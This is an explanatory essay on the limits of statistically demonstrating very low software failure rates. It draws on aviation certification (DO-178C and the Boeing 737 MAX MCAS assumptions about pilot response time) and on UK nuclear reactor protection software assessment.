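If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would need 1,000 years to accumulate the 3 billion failure-free hours required to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

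In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how long it would take to test software against such a requirement. They took a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter per hour than the airworthiness figure. A system that just met it would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years. Fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies, and with ten the wait would be 114,000 years. A single failure would still be weak evidence about the rate, so a convincing test would have to last longer.

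They allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system received one input a day and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough. Flight-control software typically handles ten or more inputs every second, which leaves little scope for testing it faster than real time.

#### Extrapolating from debugging

A *reliability growth model* seems to offer a shortcut. Programmers test a program until it fails, repair the fault and continue testing, and the model extrapolates from the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied one to an experiment in which a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, their requirement is a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

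The model predicted that the program would meet this threshold once programmers had removed 23 faults. But the last of those faults would appear only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take some 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time to find the final fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These calculations assume that the trend over the first few repairs continues across more than ten orders of magnitude, which nobody could check.

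#### Multiplying separate programs

Another proposal is to use redundancy, as hardware designers do. Three teams write separate programs to the same specification, and the system acts on the majority's output. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Each team would only have to show that its program fails no more than once in a million runs.

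This argument assumes that failures are independent, which is less plausible for programs than for electronics. Engineers can put two computers in separate boxes with separate power supplies, but programmers who face the same difficult problem may misunderstand it in the same way. Without that assumption, the system's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour, given the figures for the separate programs.

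John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, enough to reject it at the 99% confidence level. Their programs failed about 7 times in 10,000 inputs on average, so the result does not establish whether much more reliable programs would also fail together this way. Butler and Finelli point out that an experiment on such programs would produce too few joint failures to test independence. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours, independence would predict a joint failure about once in 10 billion hours. Even if the true rate were once in 10 million hours, researchers could test for a century and probably see no joint failure, which they might take as support for independence.

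#### Starting from ignorance

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), but they asked how much a clean record should change somebody's beliefs. Suppose an analyst begins by treating all failure rates as equally plausible and then sees T hours without a failure. The probability that the system will survive another t hours is

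T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a billion. The analyst would need to have already seen a billion hours without failure to expect even odds of a billion more.

The analyst can do better only by starting with strong grounds for confidence, and assessors of nuclear software have developed ways to combine such grounds with tests. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources of this confidence, including good development methods, experience with similar products and formal proof, and found none strong enough to support claims near 10⁻⁹. Butler and Finelli used classical statistical methods and arrived at the same scale of testing, so the result is unlikely to depend on one statistical approach.

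Both pairs argued that nobody could establish this level of reliability by testing. They did not claim that software cannot be this reliable. A program without faults will never fail, and some programs may have none. Butler and Finelli saw only two ways out, requiring less of the software or giving up measuring its reliability by experiment, and found neither appealing.

### What replaces measurement for software

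In civil aviation, the FAA accepts that exhaustively testing a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can determine every state the system could be in, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. Manufacturers may instead use *development assurance*, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in a system's requirements, design and implementation. This work must be more rigorous when a failure would have more serious consequences.

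The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, published by RTCA, an American standards body. It sorts software into levels A to E by the worst failure the software could contribute to, and sets objectives for every level except E, which covers software whose failure would not affect safety.

| Worst failure | Allowed probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
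| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |

The objectives include tracing each piece of code to a requirement, reviewing the design and controlling changes. Some concern how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Suppose a program deploys the spoilers, the panels that reduce a wing's lift after landing, if the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and the wheels are turning. At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the code. At level B, they must also make the decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests here: one with both conditions true, and one with each condition false while the other is true. Level A also requires people other than the developers to check more of the work.

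RTCA warns in the standard that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and that safety analysts cannot use levels as they use hardware failure rates. The table supports this warning, since the allowed probability falls by a factor of 10,000 from level C to level A, while the number of objectives rises from 62 to 71. The extra objectives may well be valuable, but nobody derived them from the allowed probabilities.

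An experiment could not easily establish the link between a program's level and its failure rate. Researchers might compare programs written to levels A and C, but they would see no failures if both groups were as reliable as intended. Butler and Finelli made the same point about development methods in general. Experiments can show which method works better only for programs of low or moderate reliability, and the ranking may be different for more reliable ones.

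A careful process is better evidence that a program contains few faults, or none, than that it fails at a particular rate. Each review or test is a chance to find a fault, and a program without faults has no failure rate to estimate. The clean software record that Rushby reported offers some support for this. But the engineers had long experience of similar systems, and aircraft have other defences against software failure, so the process is not the only explanation for the record.

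This support is limited, as the incidents that began with faulty requirements show. Programmers who meet every objective for level A may still implement the wrong behaviour. The FAA therefore also wants manufacturers to validate the requirements for the whole system by checking that they are complete and correct. This depends even more on judgement than checking the code does.

### How airliners became reliable

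If neither tests nor calculations can establish such low failure rates, the safety of airliners needs another explanation, and *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) offers one. John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, accepts that predicting extreme reliability from tests and calculations is implausible in principle. Yet regulators have certified new airliners as extremely reliable, and they have generally been right.

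He attributes this knowledge mostly to experience with earlier aircraft. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, and airlines fly large fleets of similar aircraft for millions of hours. When something goes wrong, investigators look for the cause and engineers correct it in existing aircraft and later models. A new airliner therefore inherits most of its design from aircraft whose weaknesses have already been found, sometimes through fatal accidents. The certification forecast is accurate because the new aircraft closely resembles the old ones, but what the industry learned in service is credited to the fault trees. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) develops the argument at book length and warns that official accounts of aviation safety hide the practices that produce it.

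If this is right, another industry cannot achieve the same reliability by copying the calculations. Downer mainly contrasts aircraft with nuclear reactors, which are too few for operators to accumulate comparable experience, so similar calculations for a reactor may be wrong without anyone finding out.

Regulators began the derivation for Concorde, a radical design of which only 14 entered airline service. Together these aircraft flew well under a million hours, so their record could not have confirmed even the allowance of 1 in 10 million for all system failures, let alone 1 in a billion for each. In July 2000 one of them crashed near Paris, killing 113 people, after debris from a burst tyre struck the wing and a fuel tank ruptured. A single accident is compatible with a wide range of rates, so the crash does not prove that the calculations were wrong.

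The billion-hour figure can still be useful if Downer is right. A designer who has to reach 10⁻⁹ on paper will usually need independent backups and must look for faults that could defeat them, and those practices may be worth having even if the final number is wrong. It is also hard to separate the causes he emphasises from the ones he discounts, because stable designs, large fleets, accident investigations and probability targets have coexisted for half a century. The industry has not tested the effect of removing any one of them. But his explanation, unlike the official one, shows how people could have found out that the aircraft were safe.

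It also implies that the reliability can decline if the practices do. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, broke away from an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel had been missing. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer considers it ominous that such a simple and preventable error could endanger a flight.

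No fault tree for the approved design would have given the probability of those missing bolts. The FAA asks for evidence that a catastrophic failure will not occur if the manufacturer builds the aircraft to the approved design and the operator flies and maintains it by approved procedures. The 10⁻⁹ guarantee is therefore conditional, and some of its conditions concern what people do. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a pilot's mistake. A manufacturer may assume that pilots will respond correctly to a failure if they can be expected to recognise it and the response would not overload them.

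## The seconds allowed for a pilot to respond, and the Boeing 737 MAX

When engineers assess a possible fault in an aircraft, they have to assume how the pilots would respond. Pilots who notice a fault and correct it quickly can prevent an accident, so the FAA lets manufacturers consider the pilots' response when classifying the fault's severity. The allowed failure rate depends on the severity class, so an assumption about pilots can determine whether a system needs one sensor or two.

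Suppose a fault would destroy the aircraft unless the pilots acted within a few seconds. If engineers expect the pilots to act in time, they may class the fault as major and allow it to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours. But if one crew in 100 responds too late, the fault will destroy an aircraft once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Meeting that limit would require no more than one crew in 10,000 to respond too late, a figure the manufacturer does not have to state or defend. The ban on single failures applies only to faults classed as catastrophic, so one broken part may also be enough to cause a major one.

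### What Boeing assumed about MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and tend to push the aircraft's nose up when it is already flying at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

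Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. A sensor that wrongly showed a high angle could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the American accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how Boeing assessed this fault. Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counteract it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately use the trim to remove the extra force on the control column. If the stabiliser kept moving, Boeing expected them to recognise a *runaway stabiliser* and follow the procedure,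 which includes turning off the electric trim with two cutout switches. Boeing made the same assumptions about pilots on all its models.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities convened by the FAA, gives the number of seconds in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The assessment allowed four seconds for a pilot to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so by then it would have moved

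0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which a pilot should have been able to overcome.

The House Transportation Committee's majority staff reported in September 2020 that Boeing's hazard assessment did not rate the fault as severe enough to require a second sensor. On an earlier Boeing military tanker, MCAS used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the control column, so it relied much less on the pilot diagnosing a fault quickly.

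### What the crews faced

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing 157. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the first flight lasted about twelve minutes and the second about six.

The NTSB reconstructed both flights from the preliminary accident reports. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one on the Lion Air flight and about 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian flight. Around take-off, this set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings no longer matched the first officer's, and alerts notified the crews of the disagreement. Lion Air's first officer asked a controller for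 the aircraft's altitude and speed. MCAS activated only after the crews had retracted the flaps, so they were already dealing with a stall warning and unreliable instruments when it did.

The first nose-down movement lasted 10 seconds on the Lion Air flight and 9 seconds on the Ethiopian flight. Using the trim switches would have stopped the movement, so neither crew had used them by then. The Ethiopian captain began to trim about 12 seconds after the movement began, three times the assumed response time. Both crews may have pulled on the control column much sooner, but on the 737 MAX this did not stop MCAS.

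A single response time also cannot describe what the crews did next. The Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few movements. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches after the second movement and apparently used them, following an FAA directive issued after the first crash. But the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim was working again, which suggests that they had turned the switches back on. MCAS then moved the stabiliser once more.

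Another crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight with the same fault and landed safely, but they did not respond immediately either. The captain used the cutout switches only after several nose-down movements. He turned the trim back on, saw the problem return and turned it off for the rest of the flight. The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the report did not analyse the actions of the pilots in the accidents, so it cannot be used to judge how well they flew.

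### Where the four seconds came from

The four seconds consist of one second to recognise a fault and three to react to it. Both values come from FAA guidance for test flights. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and could correct it at once, so the guidance requires the pilot to wait at least three seconds before reacting. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to treat the four seconds as a prediction that an airline pilot would respond correctly within that time.

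The panel found no studies that supported either value and could not establish what the values were based on. It traced the three seconds to guidance from 1968, when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. Pilots of more reliable aircraft may monitor it less closely. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so none had to explain why one second was enough for a confusing fault.

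The research the panel cited suggested longer times. In FAA studies published between 1997 and 2005, general aviation pilots, who mostly fly small private aircraft, took many seconds and sometimes many minutes to recognise and respond to malfunctions. These pilots usually have less training than airline crews, so the results are weak evidence about airliners. A 2013 study by Casner, Geven and Williams is more relevant because its participants were active airline pilots. They took substantially longer to respond than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event.

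Boeing also had evidence from its own simulator that some pilots might respond too slowly. In November 2012 an engineer reported on a session in which two pilots faced a runaway stabiliser during a tightening turn. One pilot, helped by the other crew member, responded in about four seconds. The second pilot took more than 10 seconds and found the condition "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether pilots who knew about MCAS would react quickly enough, or whether Boeing should reclassify the fault as catastrophic. CBS News reported that the result appeared in six internal documents and that Boeing never told the FAA about it, though it was not required to. CBS also reported that Boeing later acknowledged its assumptions about response times were incorrect.

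Two pilots are too few to estimate how often crews respond late. But the result is hard to reconcile with the reliability that the major class could require. If only one pilot in 10,000 were that slow, about one in 5,000 two-pilot sessions would include such a pilot. Even if Boeing had tested 100 pilots and the committee had found only the worst result, the chance that any of them would be that slow would have been about 1%.

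Boeing took another number from official flight-test guidance, which, like the source of the four seconds, had a different purpose. It used the number to assess an MCAS fault that it classed as hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Boeing multiplied the probability that the system would fail by 1 in 1,000, its figure for how likely the aircraft was to be in the relevant part of its flight envelope, so the system could have a failure probability as high as 10⁻⁴. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 was meant to help select test flights, not to support failure calculations.

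### Testing the response without the other alerts

Replacing four seconds with a longer time would not have fixed Boeing's tests. Boeing simulated an unwanted activation by moving the stabiliser at the speed and for the duration of an MCAS command. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the force on the column and notice the nose dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the pilots' response regardless of what caused the activation.

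A false sensor reading would have caused the same movement, but it would also have set off the stick shaker and the alerts about airspeed and altitude. Boeing did not simulate these, and the NTSB did not find them in the safety assessment for the stabiliser trim. The pilots in the simulator had one problem to identify, while the crews of the two accident flights had several and had to work out which procedure to follow first. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can narrow pilots' attention and delay their response. Even a precise measurement from Boeing's test would have been the response time for a simpler fault.

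The stabiliser also moved intermittently on the accident flights, whereas Boeing had argued that pilots would identify *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. MCAS stopped when the pilots trimmed against it and started again five seconds later. A pilot who has just stopped the stabiliser with the normal switches could reasonably conclude that the problem is under control.

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. At a review meeting a week later, participants concluded that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to a false reading, that MCAS was "small in comparison", and that no redesign was needed. The NTSB later found that these other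 reactions might lead pilots to respond late or choose the wrong procedure.

### Giving MCAS more authority

Boeing originally limited MCAS to high speeds and to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A pilot's response time then mattered much more. The table shows how far the stabiliser would move in one activation at 0.27 degrees per second.

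| Time before the pilot stops it | Limit of 0.6 degrees | Limit of 2.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 seconds | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| 10 seconds | 0.60 | 2.50 |

Under the original limit, the stabiliser would have stopped after just over two seconds, so a pilot who took 10 seconds to respond would have had no more movement to reverse than one who took four. Under the new limit, the slower pilot would have had more than twice as much to reverse as the faster one. On both accident flights, the first movement lasted about as long as MCAS took to reach 2.5 degrees.

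Stabiliser movement is only part of the danger, because the nose keeps dropping until the pilot corrects it. One pilot had called the fault catastrophic more than three years before Boeing raised the limit. A late response was therefore already a concern, and the redesign was a strong reason to re-examine the assumed response time.

Accounts differ on how far Boeing reassessed safety after changing the software. Aviation Week reported in *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* that Boeing failed to repeat its safety assessments for the updated software. The NTSB states in a footnote that pilots re-evaluated the preliminary hazard assessments in a motion simulator after the March 2016 change and kept the same classification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents, including the preliminary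 safety assessment, to describe the expanded function. It also found that nobody had adequately reviewed or validated the design assumptions.

These accounts are compatible if Boeing repeated the simulator evaluation but not the full assessment. According to the NTSB, Boeing's tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault that caused it, so another test of the same kind could not have revealed the effect of the missing alerts. The outdated documents also made it harder for the FAA to notice that the assumption had become more important.

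In June 2016, a test pilot reported that MCAS had worked against his attempts to trim the aircraft. An engineer did not consider this a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", which is close to what later happened in the Lion Air accident. Boeing told the committee that its experts had considered repeated activations from a faulty sensor and decided that crews could manage them with well-understood techniques. This judgement again depended on the assumption about pilots.

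### What changed after the accidents

Boeing's assumptions followed FAA guidance, and in a draft review after the Lion Air crash the FAA found gaps in the information it had received but no breach of its requirements. The NTSB therefore addressed all seven of its recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers of the 737 MAX and all other American airliners to re-examine every assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an uncommanded movement of the controls, and to include all the alerts that could accompany the fault. It also called for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first.

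The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA base pilots' recognition and reaction times on scientific studies that account for surprise, and that manufacturers justify the time allowed for each failure. Test pilots would then wait that full time before starting to recover.

The first three safety issues listed in the conclusion of the FAA's 737 MAX review (2022) are MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the stabiliser. Changing these features makes the outcome depend less on how quickly a pilot responds, which is safer than estimating that speed more accurately and leaving the design alone.

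In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress instructed the FAA to put more emphasis on how manufacturers document failures and the time pilots take to respond to them. The FAA implemented this instruction in its 2024 guidance on system safety. A manufacturer that relies on the crew should now verify that:

- the system actually provides the indications that the crew needs, whatever the cause of the fault and the phase of flight
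- the crew will recognise them
- the crew can reasonably be expected to complete the required actions successfully and in time

The manufacturer should consult pilots and human factors specialists about this, and may need to confirm their conclusions in a simulator or in flight. It should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. If the crew may not respond in time, the manufacturer has to decide which tasks or systems to change. The FAA adds that crew action should not replace appropriate system design.

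These rules address much of what went wrong with MCAS. They do not give a standard response time, so a manufacturer has to justify one in each case. They also do not fully meet the NTSB's request for validated methods. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that its 2024 rule on safety assessments addresses, but none of the seven from 2019 is among them. In the most recent of the four, issued in 2014, before the 737 MAX was certified, the NTSB asked the FAA to make sure that manufacturers identify and justify their assumptions when they use new technology.

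The FAA still considers it infeasible to quantify crew errors. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found that no method existed for estimating the probability of such errors in a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB thought researchers had probably developed more rigorous ways since then to assess how well a design tolerates errors. The FAA has good reason to be cautious, because error rates vary with the crew, the fault and the circumstances, and a manufacturer could use a poorly founded rate to make a weak design look acceptable. But when the FAA lets a manufacturer assume a correct response, the failure calculation comes out the same as if the error rate were zero.

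A manufacturer can test how much its conclusion depends on an assumption without knowing the error rate. The FAA's guidance is that if data cannot validate a critical assumption, the manufacturer should add conservatism or show that the conclusion would hold despite the uncertainty. For MCAS, Boeing could have repeated the assessment with a response time of 10 seconds instead of four. One of its pilots had taken that long in 2012 and called the result catastrophic.

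## Failure probabilities claimed for nuclear reactor protection software

A nuclear reactor's protection system monitors measurements such as temperature and pressure and shuts the reactor down if they indicate a dangerous fault. ONR defines the system to include everything needed to detect the fault, decide to shut down and carry out the shutdown. The system rarely has to act, so engineers describe its reliability by the *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) instead of an hourly failure rate. A demand is an occasion when the plant needs the system to act, and the pfd is the chance that it will fail to do so. If a fault requires a shutdown once every ten years and the pfd is 1 in 10,000, the system will fail to act on a fault about once in 100,000 years.

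With enough effort, testing can confirm a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000 for reactor protection software, although it cannot confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours for flight-control software. British assessors of reactor software have nevertheless relied mainly on judgement.

### The figure for Sizewell B

Sizewell B was the first British reactor with a computerised primary protection system. The minister Michael Spicer told Parliament that this system would protect against all faults, while a separate system without computers would protect against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). The reactor would apparently depend on the computerised system alone for the rarest faults.

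The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code. The Independent reported that advisers to HSE feared undetected design faults and doubted that the secondary system was a sufficient backup. The British Computer Society's task force on safety-critical software said in an open letter, also covered by The Independent, that the program was too long and complex to be completely reliable.

*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes how experts judged whether the software met its original requirement, a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000. They had evidence about how the supplier had produced the software, test results, and an analysis with MALPAS, a tool that examines code without running it. The analysis was the largest of its kind ever attempted, but it could not handle some of the more complex code. The tests were extensive but did not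 represent real demands in their proper proportions, so nobody could calculate a pfd from them. The experts agreed that the evidence was enough to support a pfd of 1 in 1,000, but not 1 in 10,000. A re-examination of the safety case for the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was sufficient.

No calculation produced the figure of 1 in 1,000. The experts moved by a factor of ten, from one round number to the next, and Littlewood gives no reason why they could not have settled on 1 in 3,000. The requirement at Sizewell also changed after the evidence fell short of it, whereas Airbus had to strengthen the A380's wing when it broke at 1.45 times its limit load. The change at Sizewell may have been justified, since the original figure could have been stricter than the plant needed, but an assessor would want to see that the new plant analysis was sound in its own right and not merely convenient.

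The secondary system made the weaker claim easier to accept. In ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors, the overall requirement for Sizewell's protection is given as 1 in 10 million, typically made up of 1 in 1,000 from the primary system and 1 in 10,000 from the secondary:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

Multiplying the two figures assumes that the systems fail independently. The justification was that the secondary system consisted of simple hardware, which is unlikely to share a fault with a large program.

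### Testing software with simulated demands

The failure-free bound applies to demands as well as to hours. At 99% confidence, a tester needs about 4,600 failure-free demands to support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000, and about 46,000 to support 1 in 10,000.

Littlewood reports that Sizewell's primary system underwent a test of the larger size, but only after licensing, so it could not have affected the experts' decision. A representative test of that size with no failures would have supported the figure of 1 in 10,000 they had declined to accept.

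Making such a test representative is difficult. Testers usually generate demands with a computer model of the plant. *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software* (May, Hughes and Lunn, 1995) points out that the model must produce inputs that the plant could have produced, and produce them as often as they would occur in operation.

Suppose that 1% of real demands come from a certain kind of pipe break, and that the software fails on 5% of these. Its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is then at least 5 in 10,000. If the testers think such breaks are a hundred times rarer than they are, they will include only four or five in 46,000 tests, with a 79% chance of seeing no failure from them. They could then claim a pfd of 1 in 10,000 for software that is at least five times worse. Serious reactor faults are rare, so their relative frequencies have to be estimated,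 often poorly.

The testers also need an *oracle*, a way to decide whether each response was correct. EDF Energy (2024) describes a method in which testers draw demands at random from a model of expected use and have a checker that detects any failure. ONR warns that creating an oracle can be difficult. It also wants every test to start with the system in the same state, and the tested system to have the same configuration as the one in the plant.

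### The limit on claims today

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now considers 1 in 10,000 to be the lowest probability of failure on demand that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system. This limit is for the most important class of system, and the limits for the two lower classes are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

The limit rests on judgement rather than a measured failure rate. ONR explains it by the state of current techniques and the complexity of software, and cites international guidance, a common position among nuclear regulators, a technical standard and a 1998 study group on computers in safety-critical applications. These sources show wide expert support for the limit. ONR says that future advances in software engineering could justify claiming a lower failure probability.

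For small programs, the number of tests needed is no obstacle to claiming a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. A claim of 1 in 100,000 would take about 460,000 failure-free demands, which is a great many if each one simulates an accident on real equipment. But *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) reports a test set-up that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core, so 32 cores would finish 460,000 tests in 45 seconds. Researchers cited in a submission to REF 2021, Britain's assessment of university research, have modelled software running on simulated hardware, which might eventually allow a similar speed-up for larger systems.

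Faster testing would not remove the other reasons for a limit. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the specification omits a type of accident, or that the oracle has the same error as the program, another 400,000 clean tests will do little to justify a claim of 1 in 100,000. These reasons make a strong case for a limit, but they do not show that it should be exactly 1 in 10,000.

ONR wants the case for software to rest mainly on evidence of what it calls production excellence and on independent checks of the finished product. It does not let a supplier claim a failure probability at the limit from testing alone. If the independent checkers find a significant number of faults, the operator must correct them, re-examine how the software was produced, and repeat enough of the checks to restore confidence.

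These requirements begin at a pfd of about 0.3, the best that ONR allows a computer-based system without a robust justification. ONR chose 0.3 so that the rule would clearly cover claims of around 0.1, the weakest that come under the main international standard. Administrative convenience is a good reason for this choice, because 0.3 only determines when the requirements apply and isn't an estimate of how often software fails.

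#### Why put a number on software at all

Ashmore shows that engineers who leave software out of probability calculations can spend money on the wrong part. They might prefer to leave it out because the figures depend so heavily on judgement. In his example, a plant fails if a program and a mechanical backup both fail, or if a third component fails. The backup has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the third component 10⁻⁵. An analyst who gives the program an absurdly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, will conclude that the third component is the main danger. But if the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the program and its backup fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times that of the third component.

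An overly pessimistic failure probability can also be misleading. A research report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) found a lack of guidance on producing best estimates for software. Without such estimates, software failures can artificially dominate a plant's risk model. ONR therefore allows different confidence levels for different purposes. A safety claim needs 95 to 99% confidence, while a plant risk model normally uses 50%. About 7,000 failure-free tests support a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000 at 50% confidence, compared with 46,000 at 99%. An assessor needs to know the confidence level to tell how much testing supports the figure.

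#### Combining two protection systems

If a plant needs a pfd below 1 in 10,000 and a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material, ONR expects the operator to provide a secondary system made of simple hardware. It accepts two computer-based systems only after a case-by-case assessment, because it "remains an open question despite significant research" whether two complex programs can be shown to fail independently. When EDF and Areva proposed the EPR, a newer reactor, ONR asked them to justify the reliability figures for the reactor's two protection systems separately and in combination.

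An assessor cannot multiply the pfds of two programs to get the probability that both fail, because separately written programs tend to fail together, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed. A demand that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other.

Littlewood proposed a way round this for a complex primary system with a simple backup. Instead of estimating how often the backup fails, the assessor estimates the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it could ever fail. The assessor then assumes the worst, that an imperfect backup fails every time the primary does. If the primary's pfd is 1 in 10,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the backup is imperfect, the combined pfd is at most

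10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

This still assumes independence, but of a more plausible kind. The backup either contains a fault or doesn't from the time engineers build it, regardless of how difficult each demand is. Burns and Littlewood warn in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* that an assessor's estimates for the two systems may be linked. An assessor who has misunderstood the plant, for example, may be too optimistic about both. The 1 in 100 figure is also a judgement, and it lowers the claimed probability of failure by a factor of 100 without any testing.

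### Claims that software is "proven in use"

A supplier may cite years of trouble-free service elsewhere instead of paying for tests. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, gives some guidelines for such claims in an annex on statistics. The standard grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4, each with a range of allowed failure rates.

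Ladkin and Littlewood consider the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. They describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 application, where a function that runs continuously must fail less than once in 10 million hours. Demonstrating this with 99% confidence takes 46 million hours of operation without failure. The client has logs covering about 100 million hours, which seems more than enough.

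Ladkin and Littlewood object that the 100 million hours are not separate trials. An operating system retains information from one hour to the next, so its behaviour may depend on everything that has happened since start-up. A single trial is therefore a whole run from start-up to shutdown, including the timing of every input. Hardly any such run will ever occur twice, and the logs cover a tiny fraction of the possible runs. Ladkin and Littlewood do not see how anybody could show that future runs will follow the same distribution as the logged ones.

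Even a restart may not produce a fresh trial. The Linux kernel reportedly leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers, so data can carry over from the previous run.

A program's surroundings can also hide a weakness. In another of their examples, developers had tried to avoid any dependence on satellite navigation signals and assured assessors that their program had none. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Running the program with a good signal, for however long, would not have revealed the dependence.

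These objections are strongest against large general-purpose software. Ladkin and Littlewood accept the statistics for a program that keeps some memory if engineers can isolate the part that makes the safety decision. In their example, one component calculates how fast a temperature is rising, and another acts if the rise is too fast. The second component retains nothing between demands, so its successes and failures can count as independent trials.

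For ready-made devices, ONR also expects the operator to have information from the manufacturer about how the product was developed, in addition to a service history. The operator should make reasonable efforts to obtain the source code for independent analysis.

### Combining tests with a partial belief

Assessors usually have evidence about a program beyond its test results. They may have read the code, checked proofs or worked with its developers before. *Bayesian inference* lets them combine this evidence with the test results. The assessor starts with a *prior*, a distribution that gives the probability of each possible pfd before testing, and updates it with the results. Few people know enough to specify a whole distribution, however, and the details they make up may affect the answer.

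Conservative Bayesian inference avoids some of this invention. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the result for the least favourable prior consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) traces the method through work by Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues in 2011, Strigini and Povyakalo in 2013, and Zhao and colleagues from 2015 onwards.

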